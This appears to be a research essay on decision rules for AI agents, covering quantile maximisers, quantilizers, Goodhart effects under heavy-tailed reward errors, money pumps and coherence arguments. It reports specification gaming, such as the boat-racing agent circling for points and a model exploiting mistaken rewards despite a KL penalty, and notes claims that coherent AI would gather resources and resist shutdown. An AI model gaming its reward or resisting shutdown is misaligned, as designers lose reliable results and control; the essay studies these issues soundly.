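(1 − a)/f(q) if z is below q, and −a/f(q) if z is above q

Here q is the a-quantile of profits and f(q) is the density of outcomes around it. The effect of z depends on which side of q it falls on, not on its size. But if outcomes near q are rare, f(q) is small and the estimate moves a lot.

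How the quantile is estimated also matters. If a bank fits a normal distribution to its data and calculates VaR from that, the effect of an extra observation grows with the square of its size. An AI agent that fitted normal distributions to its experience would therefore lose the protection that quantiles are supposed to provide.

Cont and colleagues also found a conflict between robustness and diversification. Suppose an agent with τ = 0.05 has $100 to put into two independent loans, each with a 4% chance of total loss. If it puts everything into one loan, its quantile is a loss of zero, because 4% is below its threshold. If it puts $50 into each, the chance of losing at least $50 is 7.84%, so its quantile is a loss of $50. It therefore prefers to put everything into one loan. Within the broad class of measures that Cont and colleagues studied, all those that never penalise diversification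 fail their test of robustness.

One compromise is to average VaR over a range of levels that excludes the most extreme losses. Armstrong's mean of three quartiles is a simple version. Such averages can be robust, though they may still penalise diversification. Cont and colleagues note that if the excluded part is smaller than one observation's share of the data, nobody could tell the result from expected shortfall. The distinction between robust and non-robust measures therefore looks rather artificial.

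Krätschmer, Schied and Zähle (2012) argue in *Comparative and qualitative robustness for law-invariant risk measures* that a measure that is robust by the usual statistical standard must be largely insensitive to tails, because two distributions can be close by that standard and still have completely different tails. The financial crisis had shown how costly it was to misjudge tails. Even the ordinary mean is not robust by this standard. They propose an index that runs from full sensitivity to the tail up to robustness in the classical sense, with most measures in between. This seems a better way to think about the choice, because an agent that must avoid disasters needs some sensitivity to the tail.

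Embrechts, Schied and Wang (2018) give a reply that is more damaging for quantile maximisers in *Robustness in the Optimization of Risk Measures*. The earlier work measured the risk of a fixed portfolio, but an investor who knows that VaR is the standard will choose a portfolio that looks good by that measure. Embrechts and colleagues let an investor optimise a position under an estimated model of the market, then asked how its risk would change if the true model were slightly different.

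In one of their problems, the investor must raise a fixed sum by accepting losses of between zero and some maximum. To minimise VaR at the 99% level, the investor typically takes the maximum loss in states with a total probability of exactly 1%, and a smaller, constant loss everywhere else. VaR doesn't measure the size of losses in the worst 1% of cases, so the optimiser puts the largest losses there. If those states are slightly more likely than modelled, VaR jumps to the maximum loss. They conclude that VaR has the "poorest possible robustness" in optimisation. Expected shortfall is generally robust in the same problems, since a small error in the model changes it only a little.

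The same thing happens to a median maximiser that can adjust its plans. Suppose plan B comes in many versions, and each extra percentage point of risk adds 10 cents to the gain. The agent will choose the version with the highest risk below 50%. Armstrong's median maximiser accepted a risk of death of just under 50% for the same reason. So a designer can't count on luck to avoid the jump from 12 to −1,000, because an agent with enough options will look for plans right beside it, where a tiny error in its beliefs is enough to turn a good median into a disastrous one.

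### Errors in the reward

Designers often can't specify what they want, so they train an AI on a proxy. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) describes an AI that was trained to maximise its score in a boat-racing game. It drove in a small circle, hitting the same boost over and over, and never finished the race.

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the proxy reward U as the sum of the true value V and an error X. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. When an agent selects for high U, the result depends on the tail of X. An error is heavy-tailed if the probability that it exceeds a given level falls more slowly than any exponential as the level rises.

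Suppose we select only the actions whose proxy reward, the sum of true value and error, is above some threshold, and we keep raising the threshold. When the sum of two heavy-tailed quantities is very large, usually one of them is enormous. If the error is independent of the true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, an extreme proxy reward nearly always results from an extreme error. The average true value of the selected actions then falls back towards the average for all actions. If the error's tail is light enough, and true value has no upper limit, the average true value of the selected actions instead rises without limit.

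Developers who train language models on human ratings usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original model. They measure this distance with the KL divergence, which averages log(P/Q) over the new model's responses, where P and Q are the probabilities of a response under the new and original models. Kwa and colleagues prove that this penalty can't be relied on if errors in the reward are heavy-tailed. Suppose the original model gives a certain response once in a billion times, and that response earns a mistaken reward of a million. A new model that gives it once in a thousand times raises its average reward by about 1,000, at a KL divergence of only about 0.013. With heavy-tailed errors, there are always responses extreme enough to raise the average reward in this way, while the model's true value hardly changes.

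A median objective would block this particular exploit, because a response that occurs once in a thousand times has almost no effect on the median reward. To push the median above some very high level, the new model would have to exceed that level at least half the time. If the original model does so once in a million times, the KL divergence must be at least 6.2, so the penalty would discourage the change to some degree. Kwa and colleagues point out that a bounded reward also prevents the problem. But the bound has to apply to each reward before averaging. If it applies only to the average, the model gains little beyond a certain point and does best by staying close to the original, with no improvement in true value.

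Maximising the median doesn't help when the agent can reliably get a mistaken reward. The boat scored highly nearly every time it drove in its circle, so the median and other quantiles of that strategy's score were high too. Using only the ranking of outcomes doesn't help either, because the score ranked circling above finishing the race. Maximising a quantile can protect an agent from rare mistakes in its reward, but an agent that searches hard for high rewards will look for mistakes it can exploit reliably.

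Heavy-tailed errors may be uncommon in practice. Kwa and colleagues tested two reward models, based on language models with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, and found rewards broadly consistent with light tails. They also searched for sequences of tokens with unusually high rewards. Using the best sequence 1% of the time would have raised the average reward by only about 0.02, at a KL divergence of more than 13. But these models are small by today's standards, and other sources of reward, such as profits or user numbers, could well have heavier tails.

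### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor's quantilizer limits how hard an agent searches. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Taylor worked, explains the procedure. The agent starts with a distribution of actions that its designers trust, such as the actions a human might take. It ranks these by expected utility and picks at random from the top share q.

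Suppose people offered the three plans choose plan A 98% of the time and plans B and C 1% of the time each. If the agent's utility is simply dollars, it ranks plan C first, plan A second and plan B last. With q = 10%, it takes plan C 10% of the time and plan A the other 90%.

Taylor's main result limits the harm that a quantilizer can do. If the trusted distribution gives an action probability γ(a), the quantilizer takes it with probability at most γ(a)/q. So for any cost that is never negative, even one the designers haven't thought of:

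expected cost of the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected cost of the trusted distribution

With q = 10%, the expected harm is at most ten times what it would be if the agent imitated people. No other strategy with the same guarantee has a higher expected utility, because the quantilizer gives the best actions as much probability as the guarantee allows. A KL penalty offers no such guarantee. In the earlier example, the language model made a one-in-a-billion response a million times more likely, whereas this quantilizer could make it at most ten times more likely.

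The choice of q still matters a lot. Suppose the true values of actions follow a standard normal distribution, but a glitch adds 100 to the score of one action in a thousand. The agent sees only the scores.

| Share q | Selected actions with the glitch | Average true value, harmless glitch | Average true value, glitch that costs 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (imitation) | 0.1% | 0 | −0.05 |
| 10% | 1% | 1.74 | 1.24 |
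| 1% | 10% | 2.43 | −2.57 |
| 0.1% | 100% | 0 | −50 |

If the glitch is harmless, selecting harder helps at first, but then the entire gain disappears, much as Kwa and colleagues' theorem predicts for heavy-tailed errors. If the glitch is harmful, the average harm rises from 0.05 to 0.5, 5 and 50, exactly as fast as Taylor's bound allows. The designers would see only the scores, which improve at every step. *Embedded Agency* (2019) warns more generally that selecting harder seems to improve performance until a failure that may be sudden. It also raises the questions of where a trusted distribution would come from and how to estimate its expected error.

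The guarantee also has conditions. Carey divides an agent's performance into the reward its designers specified and a hidden part they left out. A quantilizer offers the best guarantee if the hidden part has an upper limit but could be very negative. If it could be arbitrarily large in both directions, only plain imitation has any guarantee, because the demonstrations may contain enormous hidden benefits that a quantilizer would lose. MIRI mentions a similar weakness. If ordinary human actions tend to have very good or very bad consequences, ten times their expected harm could be enormous.

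MIRI also reports that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. With q = 10%, each choice can make an action up to ten times more likely than under the trusted distribution, so ten separate choices could make a particular sequence of actions up to ten billion times more likely. Expected harm that depends on the whole sequence could grow by the same factor. Quantilizing over whole policies avoids this, but the agent then has to search through complete plans.

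Carey tested quantilizers in three simple environments: a car that has to get over a hill, a hopping robot and a pinball game. In each one, an agent trained only on the proxy earned a high proxy reward but performed badly at the real task. The pinball agent, for instance, trapped the ball between two bumpers. Quantilizers did better than these agents in all three environments. With q = 1%, the quantilizer was also substantially better than plain imitation at hopping, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two environments, including pinball, the only one where Taylor's guarantee applied.

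LessWrong's *Quantilization* page therefore calls the quantilizer more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. It's also unclear whether a quantilizer would remain one. *Embedded Agency* argues that a quantilizer has no special reason to preserve its method when it modifies itself or builds another agent. MIRI is more hopeful, reasoning that handing over to a maximiser would probably be bizarre by human standards, so the trusted distribution would give that action very little probability. This defence is weaker if people often build maximisers, since a quantilizer that imitates them may do so too.

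## Money pumps against agents that violate Independence

On the three-plan menu, a median maximiser preferred plan B to plan A, but preferred A to B when each plan had a 25% chance of falling through. The agent loses no money through these preferences if it faces the two choices separately, but if it faces them one after the other, somebody can charge it for changing its mind.

### The two-stage gamble

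Suppose an agent faces a 20% chance of losing $2,000 straight away. If it escapes that loss, it chooses between plan A (a sure $10) and plan B (a 60% chance of $12, otherwise a loss of $1,000). It knows all of this at the start.

Plan A gives a median maximiser an 80% chance of ending up with $10, so the plan's median is $10. Plan B gives it a 20% chance of losing $2,000, a 32% chance of losing $1,000 and a 48% chance of winning $12. The total chance of a loss is 52%, so the median is −$1,000. The agent therefore strongly prefers plan A at the start. But once it has escaped the early loss, plan A has a median of $10 and plan B has a median of $12, so it now prefers plan B.

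An expected-utility maximiser never reverses in this way, because the risk of the early loss shrinks the gap in expected utility between the two plans to 80% of its size without changing which plan is better. The two-stage gamble has a mean of −$392 with plan A and −$714.24 with plan B, so a mean maximiser prefers plan A both at the start and later.

How much a median maximiser loses from the reversal depends on how it treats its own future choices. A naive agent picks the plan that looks best now without asking whether it will stick to it. Suppose such an agent starts with plan B, and a trader offers to switch it to plan A for $1. The agent accepts, because this raises its median from −1,000 to 9. If it escapes the early loss, the trader offers to switch it back for another $1. Plan B now has a median of 10 after both payments, against 9 for plan A, so the agent accepts again and ends up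 with its original plan, having paid $2.

A sophisticated agent predicts its later choices and takes them as given. It would refuse the first of those trades, knowing that it would only switch back. But suppose it starts with plan A and the option of changing to plan B later, and the trader offers to remove that option for $5. The agent knows that it would use the option, which would give it a median of −1,000. Paying gives it a median of 5, so it pays. Whatever happens, it ends up $5 poorer than if it had stuck to plan A.

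The agent would pay any price below $1,010. At $1,009, it has an 80% chance of losing $999 overall and a 20% chance of losing $3,009. Compared with letting itself take plan B, it is $1 better off in 32% of cases and more than $1,000 worse off in the rest.

A resolute agent chooses the best plan at the start and carries it out, so it ignores the trader and takes plan A.

| Median maximiser | Early loss (20%) | Early loss avoided (80%) | What it could have had for free |
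|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | −2,001 | 10 or −1,002 | −2,000 early, or 12 or −1,000 later |
| Sophisticated | −2,005 | 5 | −2,000 early, or 10 later |
| Resolute | −2,000 | 10 | the same |

### Gustafsson's argument for Independence

Sophisticated agents never make a plan that they will later abandon. This protects them from the naive agent's loss, but not from paying the $5. *On The Independence Axiom*, a forum essay, therefore overstates the protection when it describes them as immune to money pumps on these grounds.

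*Money-Pump Arguments*, by Johan Gustafsson, builds a general argument on this second kind of loss. It applies to any agent that prefers X to Y, but prefers a mixture of Y and Z to a mixture of X and Z with the same odds. In the two-stage gamble, X is plan B, Y is plan A and Z is the loss of $2,000. The agent starts with the mixture of Y and Z. An exploiter will offer to swap Y for X if chance leads to Y, but will leave before chance decides if the agent pays a small fee. The agent foresees that it would accept the swap, which would leave it with the mixture it likes less, so it pays the fee. It could have kept the better mixture for free by turning down both offers.

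The agent must know the whole set-up in advance, since losing money to somebody who knows more than you need not be irrational. A common problem with backward induction, which means working out the last choice first, is that it often assumes an agent would still trust its own rationality after making an irrational choice. This argument avoids that problem because the agent pays at the first step and has no further choices.

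Apart from the possibility of the set-up itself, Gustafsson needs five premises:

- The agent takes into account what it would rationally choose later.
- If it prefers one gamble to another, it would pay at least some small amount to get the one it prefers.
- What it is rational to choose at any point depends only on what the agent can still reach from there. He calls this Decision-Tree Separability.
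- A rational agent that knows the set-up doesn't pay for something it could keep for free.
- If some preferences would lead an otherwise rational agent to do so in some possible situation, those preferences are irrational.

This rules out reversals, but the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem also excludes agents that prefer X to Y and become indifferent once both are mixed with Z. To extend the argument to them, Gustafsson assumes that making one possible outcome of a gamble worse always makes the gamble worse. Quantile maximisers reject this, as the median maximiser did when it didn't care whether plan B lost $1,000 or $10. But the basic pump still works on them if τ is strictly between 0 and 1, because they also have full reversals. It never works on an agent that looks only at the worst outcome, because adding the same risk to two gambles can make their worst outcomes equal but can't reverse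 their order.

### A pump for rank-dependent agents

The two-stage gamble doesn't work as a money pump against the rank-dependent agent with linear utility and r(p) = p². At the start, the agent values plan A at −713.6 and plan B at about −1,126.8. It still prefers plan A later, as it did when choosing from the three-plan menu.

A different gamble does work as a money pump against this agent. Suppose the agent has a 50% chance of winning $100 straight away, and otherwise chooses between a sure $30 and a coin flip for $100 or nothing. At the start, planning to take the $30 scores 30 + 0.25 × 70 = 47.5. Planning to flip the coin gives a 75% chance of $100 overall, which scores 56.25. But if the agent misses the early prize, the coin flip scores only 25, so it prefers the sure $30. A sophisticated agent will therefore pay up to $8.75 at the start to have the $30 option removed.

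This agent plans boldly and then becomes cautious, which is the reverse of what the median maximiser did. Its plan relied on the good chance of winning $100 early, and once that chance has gone, it gives more weight to the possibility of ending up with nothing.

### Risks already borne

An agent that violates Independence can still avoid these losses, but it has to give up at least one of three conditions that together imply Independence. Lotito identifies these conditions in *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice*. Reduction requires that only the overall probabilities of the outcomes matter, not the stages in which chance settles them. Dynamic consistency requires the agent to carry out its plans. Separability requires it to treat each later choice as if facing it afresh.

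The naive agent gives up dynamic consistency. The sophisticated agent gives up part of reduction, because it would choose plan A if it could do so for free in a single step with no later option, but it rejects the same plan as unrealistic when it has to carry it out in stages. A quantile maximiser can also give up reduction by working backwards and valuing the later choice at that choice's median, but it then maximises something other than the overall quantile.

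In *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, Machina (1989) gives up separability instead. He argues that an agent whose preferences violate Independence should not ignore the risks it has already run when it evaluates a later choice. Those risks are, in words that Lotito quotes, "gone in the sense of having been consumed", but they are still relevant. After escaping the early loss, a median maximiser that follows Machina still counts the 20% chance of losing $2,000. It compares a median of 10 with a median of −1,000, as it did at the start, and takes plan A.

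In his best-known example, a mother has one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She doesn't mind which child gets it, but she would rather flip a coin than choose. Abigail wins the flip. If only the remaining options mattered, the mother should now want to flip again, yet she gives Abigail the treat. Gustafsson replies that she cares about fairness, so a treat that Abigail wins fairly is a different outcome from one that her mother hands to her. This seems right, and it makes the example less useful to a median maximiser, because escaping a loss of $2,000 doesn't make plan A fairer or plan B more dangerous.

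McClennen (1990), in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice*, defends resolute choice, which leads to the same behaviour, on practical grounds. Suppose an agent has a 34% chance of reaching a choice between $2,400 for sure and a 33/34 chance of $2,500, and otherwise gets nothing. At the start it prefers the plan of gambling, which gives it a 33% chance of $2,500 overall, but if it reaches the choice it will want the sure $2,400. It is also offered a way to avoid the later choice, which is a 34% chance of $2,401 and otherwise $1. A sophisticated agent accepts this offer, although it prefers the plan of gambling. A resolute agent turns it down and carries out the plan. If money pumps matter because they leave agents worse off by their own standards, it is odd to use them against an agent that avoids the loss by sticking to its plan.

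### Gustafsson's case against resolute choice

Gustafsson thinks resolute choice looks attractive only until someone explains how it works. He finds six explanations in the literature and rejects them all.

On the simplest account of sticking to a plan, the agent carries out plan A although it now prefers plan B. Gustafsson considers this irrational because the agent's preferences already include everything it cares about. A defender can say that the agent does better than it would have done without a plan. Gustafsson answers that this was a good reason for plan A at the start, but the agent's alternative is now plan B, which it prefers.

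Adopting the plan might instead change the agent's preferences, so that it prefers plan A when the time comes. It then escapes the pump, but only by acquiring different preferences, which suggests that something was wrong with the old ones. Or adopting the plan might make the agent unable to deviate, though Gustafsson objects that people can usually still break the plans they make. If the agent can bind itself, that is an extra option that the original problem didn't include, and an exploiter can construct a case in which it is not worth using.

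This last objection seems weaker for AI agents, because a designer might be able to fix an agent's policy before it starts work, without any loss to the agent. Armstrong's median maximiser would be resolute in this sense, since it chooses one policy for life. That would stop anyone from exploiting its preferences, which may be all the designer wants, but it doesn't show that those preferences are rational.

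The agent might also have a second-order preference for being steadfast. Gustafsson says this belongs among its ordinary preferences, which are supposed to cover everything. This leads to the version closest to Machina's, in which each outcome includes how the agent reached it. "Taking plan A as planned" is then a different outcome from "taking plan A", and the agent can prefer it to plan B. Gustafsson questions why it would, since the reasons for making the plan no longer apply and having made it is not itself a reason to follow it. He also thinks it irrational to want to avoid being money-pumped for its own sake, because the free option is a sunk cost by the time the agent could act on this wish.

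In the mildest version, the agent keeps to its plan unless it prefers to deviate. That doesn't help in the two-stage gamble, because there the agent prefers to deviate.

These objections are strong if an agent's preferences at a given moment concern only what it can still get. Machina and McClennen reject this assumption, called Decision-Tree Separability, so Gustafsson can't expect to persuade them by charging that the agent acts against its own preferences. His question about why an escaped risk should matter doesn't depend on separability in the same way, and it is hard for a median maximiser to answer. Suppose two copies of the agent have the same money and beliefs and face the same choice between plans A and B. One has just escaped a 20% chance of losing $2,000 and takes plan A, while the other hasn't and takes plan B. It is hard to see what the first copy knows or wants that could justify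 the difference.

### Buchak's answer

In *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, Buchak replies to a version of the problem from the philosopher Briggs. A rank-dependent agent can choose between two gambles now, or first accept some free information and a small bonus. It knows the information would lead it to choose the gamble it doesn't currently prefer, so it turns down both the information and the bonus, even though it could have accepted them and still taken the gamble it wanted.

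Buchak agrees that naive agents are irrational, and that it is irrational to choose one plan when a better one is available whatever happens. But she argues that the better plan wasn't available to the sophisticated agent. Sophisticated choice makes sense if an agent is a series of "time-slices", each of which makes its own decisions and can influence later slices only as it might influence other people. No time-slice can both accept the information and settle the later choice, so none of them could choose the better plan. Two people can similarly reach a result they both dislike, although each did the best they could given what the other would do. On the standard view in game theory, that is unfortunate, but neither of them is irrational.

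If an agent is instead a single thing that lasts through time, it can choose whole plans, so it should be resolute and will then lose nothing. Buchak argues that critics can't combine these two views by having the agent treat its future choices as fixed and then blaming it for not choosing differently. She doesn't decide which view is right.

In reply, Gustafsson accepts that the agent's first choice may be rational given its preferences. He criticises the preferences themselves, because they are why the agent can't rely on its later self.

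| Position | What the agent does in the pump | Premise denied |
|---|---|---|
| Machina | keeps its first choice for free | Separability, because past risks still count |
| McClennen | keeps its first choice for free | Separability, because the plan still counts |
| Buchak, resolute agent | keeps its first choice for free | Separability |
| Buchak, sophisticated agent | pays | that it could have kept its first choice for free, and that its preferences are therefore irrational |

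The reply for sophisticated agents is a reasonable defence of each decision, but someone designing an AI agent is choosing one rule for all its time-slices, and has good reason to avoid a rule that makes them pay to restrain each other. The reply for resolute agents has a different problem. Thoma (2019), in *Risk aversion and the long run*, argues that if rational agents are guided by their attitudes to courses of action that extend over time, Buchak's theory makes approximately the same recommendations as expected utility. The weighting function may therefore make little difference to the choices of an agent that plans on a large enough scale to escape every pump.

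### How often the trap arises

Every pump of this kind needs a chance event before the choice, and the event's probability has to fall within a certain range. In the two-stage gamble, a median maximiser reverses its preference only if the chance of the early loss is at least one in six and less than one in two. If the chance is lower, the agent prefers plan B from the start. If it is higher, the median is −2,000 under both plans, so the agent is indifferent between them.

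The exploiter also has to know the agent's attitude to risk. With a 20% chance of the early loss, only agents with a τ above 0.4 and up to 0.52 reverse their preference. Agents with a higher τ want plan B at both times, while those with a τ of 0.4 or below never want it and won't pay to have it removed. Similarly, the gamble that trapped the rank-dependent agent had to be chosen to fit its r. An exploiter who has watched an agent for long enough could probably work out τ or r, but one who has to guess will often make offers that the agent declines.

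Finally, the money pump requires the agent to foresee the choice. In *Dynamic Consistency and Ambiguity*, a paper on theories of choice with unknown probabilities, Hill (2013) argues that dynamic consistency concerns the contingencies an agent actually plans for, not those a theorist selects. An agent that first thought about plans A and B after escaping the early loss has not gone back on any plan, and has had no reason to pay $5.

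Deliberate exploitation may therefore be rare, but the same preferences can do damage without an exploiter. Suppose the median maximiser can commit to plan A or plan B now, or wait to see whether it escapes the early loss and then decide. Waiting is free, and most people would wait. The agent commits to plan A immediately, even if somebody offers it $5 to wait, because it knows that it would choose plan B if it waited. Gustafsson doesn't treat giving up a sure benefit as proof of irrationality, since with infinitely many offers even sensible agents may have to do it. It is still a bad habit in an agent that should run an easy test before it acts, and agents very often have to decide whether to find out more before acting.

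The rarity of these cases does not count against Gustafsson's conclusion. He is asking which preferences are rational, so he needs only one possible case. But their frequency matters to a designer who wants to know how much money an agent will lose, and to anyone who predicts that such losses will push AI systems towards maximising expected utility.

### Whether Continuity adds another pump

A median maximiser also violates the version of Continuity given earlier, but its jump from 12 to −1,000 is not enough to make it vulnerable to a money pump. Gustafsson uses a weaker version of the axiom. Given a good, a middling and a bad option, it requires only that some mixture of the good and the bad is better than the middling one, and that some other mixture is worse. The median maximiser meets this requirement for 12, 10 and −1,000, because it prefers a 60% chance of 12 (and otherwise −1,000)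 to a sure 10, and prefers a sure 10 to a 40% chance of 12.

A median-maximising agent fails the test when a gamble is balanced exactly on the median. Suppose it holds a coin flip for $20 or nothing, which has a median of $0 under the lower-median convention. For $9, a trader offers it a one-in-a-trillion chance of swapping the coin flip for a sure $30. This lowers the probability of the worst outcome to just below 50%, which raises the median to $11 after the fee, so the agent pays $9 for almost nothing. If it doesn't take future offers into account, it will pay again when the trader returns.

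Gustafsson calls such cases almost money pumps, because there is always some chance, however small, that the exploiter has to deliver. He still finds it compelling that a rational agent wouldn't pay a fixed sum for a vanishingly small chance, though perhaps less compelling than the corresponding claim about an ordinary money pump. He also mentions a rule that violates only Continuity, and nobody can pump an agent who follows it into a sure loss. The rule ranks gambles by their chance of the worst outcome, and uses the chance of the next-worst only to break ties. So violating Continuity alone doesn't make an agent exploitable in the strict sense.

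### Sure losses and disliked gambles

Paying $5 to remove plan B is a different sort of mistake from choosing plan B. In every case, the payment leaves the agent poorer than another course it could have followed, and the agent prefers more money. Choosing plan B leaves it $2 richer than plan A in 60% of cases. Somebody who dislikes the 40% chance of losing $1,000 disagrees with the agent about which risks are worth taking, but can't show that the agent gave up money for nothing.

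Expected-utility maximisers can make choices that look just as bad. The one that cared only about getting at least $12 also took plan B. A mean maximiser takes plan C and gets nothing 99% of the time. No money pump of the kind described here works on either agent. Immunity to money pumps shows that an agent's choices are consistent, but it is very little evidence that its user would want them.

Each time a median maximiser takes plan B instead of plan A, it gives up $402.80 on average, far more than the $5 it loses to the trader. Making it resolute would save the $5, but it would still take plan B if it faced the two plans with no earlier risk.

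## What coherence arguments imply about advanced AI

Many people in AI safety use the money pump argument to predict that capable AI systems will end up maximising expected utility, because systems that don't will keep losing things they value. If this prediction is right, building a quantile maximiser may be a waste of time, because a capable one would not remain one.

### The argument and its missing theorem

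The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave an early version in 2007. A year later, in *The Basic AI Drives*, he wrote that a system's preferences always fit the expectation of some utility function, unless it has vulnerabilities that make it "lose resources without benefit". Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, developed the idea and made it popular. The usual argument runs as follows:

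- If an agent doesn't act as if it maximised expected utility, there is some situation in which it will follow a dominated strategy. This means that another available strategy is better in some respect the agent cares about, and worse in none.
- Sufficiently advanced AI systems won't follow dominated strategies.
- So sufficiently advanced AI systems will act as if they maximised expected utility.

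People who make this argument often add that such systems will gather resources and resist being shut down. Yudkowsky says that a family of theorems supports the first step, and that no rival to expected utility has anything comparable.

Elliott Thornley, who later co-wrote Forethought's proposal for risk-averse AIs, replied in 2023 with *There are no coherence theorems*, a forum post under the name EJT. He looked up the theorems people cite and found that none states the first step.

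| Theorem | What it shows | Why it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern, Savage, Bolker–Jeffrey | Agents whose preferences satisfy certain axioms act as if they maximised expected utility | It doesn't mention dominated strategies |
| Dutch book theorems | Agents accept bets that guarantee a loss if and only if their degrees of belief break certain rules of probability | They constrain beliefs, not preferences |
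| Cox | Degrees of belief that satisfy certain axioms behave like probabilities | It concerns only beliefs |
| Complete Class | A policy is undominated if and only if it maximises expected utility for some probabilities that exclude no possible circumstances | It assumes Completeness and Transitivity |

Money-pump arguments could fill the gap, but they rely on assumptions that may be false, so they are not theorems. Thornley concentrates on Completeness. Suppose an agent has no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album, and still has none when a dollar is added to the egg. Thornley calls this a preferential gap. It differs from indifference, because an indifferent agent would take whichever option came with the dollar.

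Such an agent might swap the egg for the album, and then the album for the egg minus a dollar. But its preferences don't require the second swap. It can adopt a policy of never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. Thornley proves that an agent can follow this policy without ever acting against a preference, provided its strict preferences are transitive and it foresees its choices. Since Gustafsson's money pumps for the other axioms assume Completeness, Thornley thinks they don't work against an agent with incomplete preferences.

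Many commenters disliked the title because they thought von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem was obviously a coherence theorem of some kind. One of them tried to supply the missing proof, arguing that a money pump rules out circular preferences and that, where an agent's preferences have a gap, an exploiter can get it to trade in whichever direction completes the pump. The commenter used the Complete Class Theorem for the remaining step. Thornley answered that the first pump rules out only cycles, which is less than Transitivity requires, and that his policy blocks the second. Another commenter pointed out that an agent following the policy would come to look as if its preferences were complete, since its past choices would settle more and more of its later ones. Thornley agreed, but said that this might take a very long time or never happen.

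Thornley seems clearly right about what the theorems prove. It is harder to tell whether real AI systems would use his policy, and he now doubts that they will know in advance which trades they will face.

### Quantile agents have no gaps

None of this helps to defend quantile maximisers or rank-dependent agents. Their preferences are complete and transitive but violate Independence, and Thornley's policy does not address objections to that violation.

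In the two-stage gamble, a median maximiser that has escaped the early loss strictly prefers plan B. If it sticks to plan A, it acts against its current preference, whereas an agent with a gap in its preferences would be picking one of two options it doesn't rank.

A commenter described a case where following the policy would be foolish. An agent turns down X for a better-looking gamble, gets a bad result, and then refuses a slightly worse version of X just because it had once turned down X. Thornley agreed, and limited the policy to cases where no uncertainty has been resolved since the earlier choice. But a money pump for Independence always has a chance event between the plan and the later choice, so the corrected policy never applies to it.

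A designer could deliberately create gaps in an agent's preferences. Suppose an agent prefers one gamble to another only if neither its 0.3-quantile nor its median is worse and at least one is better. At the start of the two-stage gamble, it prefers plan A, whose 0.3-quantile and median are both 10, compared with −1,000 for plan B. After it escapes the early loss, plan A has the higher 0.3-quantile but plan B has the higher median, so the agent prefers neither and can carry out plan A without conflict. This protection is only partial, because if plan B had a 25% chance of its loss and the early loss had a 35% chance, the agent would prefer plan A at the start and plan B later, with no gap.

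The Complete Class Theorem applies directly to quantile maximisers, since they already meet its assumptions, but it doesn't rule out the median maximiser's choice of plan B. With outcomes valued in dollars, plan B is undominated because it beats plan A whenever it succeeds. A mean maximiser would therefore choose plan B under some probabilities, specifically if it thought the chance of success was above about 99.8%. The median maximiser thinks the chance is 60%, so it acts like an expected-value maximiser with beliefs that it doesn't hold.

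The sophisticated median maximiser that pays $5 to remove plan B follows a dominated strategy, which no assignment of probabilities could justify, but a resolute one does not. So a median maximiser can avoid dominated strategies if it carries out its plans and breaks ties sensibly.

### Would an advanced AI avoid exploitation?

In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (2023), the philosopher Adam Bales identifies and rejects three claims behind the argument: that violating any of the four axioms makes an agent exploitable, that advanced AI won't be exploitable, and that knowing it maximises expected utility would help us predict what it does.

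His objection to the first claim concerns Continuity, for which there is only an "almost" money pump. This does little to defend quantile maximisers, which also violate Independence.

The second claim has some support, since developers will work hard to make AI systems competent, and exploitable systems are presumably less competent. But company boards also face strong pressure to make good decisions, and many vote by majority, which can produce circular preferences. Suppose Alice and Bob prefer X to Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X. The board then prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, even if each member is consistent. Boards still vote this way, presumably because hardly anyone exploits them or because voting has other advantages.

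Satisfying the axioms also protects an agent less than it seems to. Fraudsters usually profit by lying, and investors by knowing more than other people do, and neither method requires the other party to have inconsistent preferences. Similarly, somebody who wanted a median maximiser's money wouldn't need a two-stage gamble. They could offer it plan B and take the other side of the bet, gaining $392.80 on average.

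Protecting an AI by making its preferences consistent also has drawbacks. The same work could go into teaching it about finance, which might protect it better. Exact expected-utility maximisation is also computationally intractable for an agent with a detailed model of the world. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction to the field for mathematicians, likewise treats the assumption of unlimited computing power as a serious drawback of the classical picture.

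Bales accepts a weaker claim, that advanced AI will face some pressure to behave more like an unexploitable agent, especially in common situations and where exploitation is a real danger. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) reaches a similar conclusion and adds that the pressure may often be too weak to matter.

His third objection is that any behaviour maximises some utility function. An agent that pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to get the apple back seems to have circular preferences, but it may value a banana most at one moment, a carrot at the next and an apple after that. We can say something definite about an agent only if we restrict what its utility function can depend on. The naive median maximiser that paid $2 to end up where it started violates expected utility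 theory only if we assume that it cares about just its final wealth.

Even with that restriction, utility functions over money can lead to plan A, plan B or plan C, as we saw at the beginning. So even if the coherence argument succeeded completely, we couldn't use it to predict which of the three plans an advanced AI would choose.

### One choice for a lifetime

Armstrong's median maximiser makes a single "ultra-choice" of policy and so never goes back on a plan. A commenter on *Median utility rather than mean?* described this as updateless decision theory with medians. Under updateless decision theory, an agent uses its initial beliefs to choose the best rule for responding to whatever it might observe, then follows that rule.

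The reader objected that an agent can be inconsistent between possible worlds even if it makes only one decision in each. Plans A and B also show this. Suppose the agent has a 4/9 chance of facing a simple choice between the two plans and a 5/9 chance of facing the two-stage gamble. A median maximiser that waits to see which problem it has will prefer plan B in the first case and plan A in the second, and would pay $1 in either case to get the plan it prefers. This gives it a 4/9 chance of plan A, a 4/9 chance of plan B and a 1/9 chance of the early loss, minus the dollar. It could have had the same chances for free by choosing plan A in the first case and plan B in the second.

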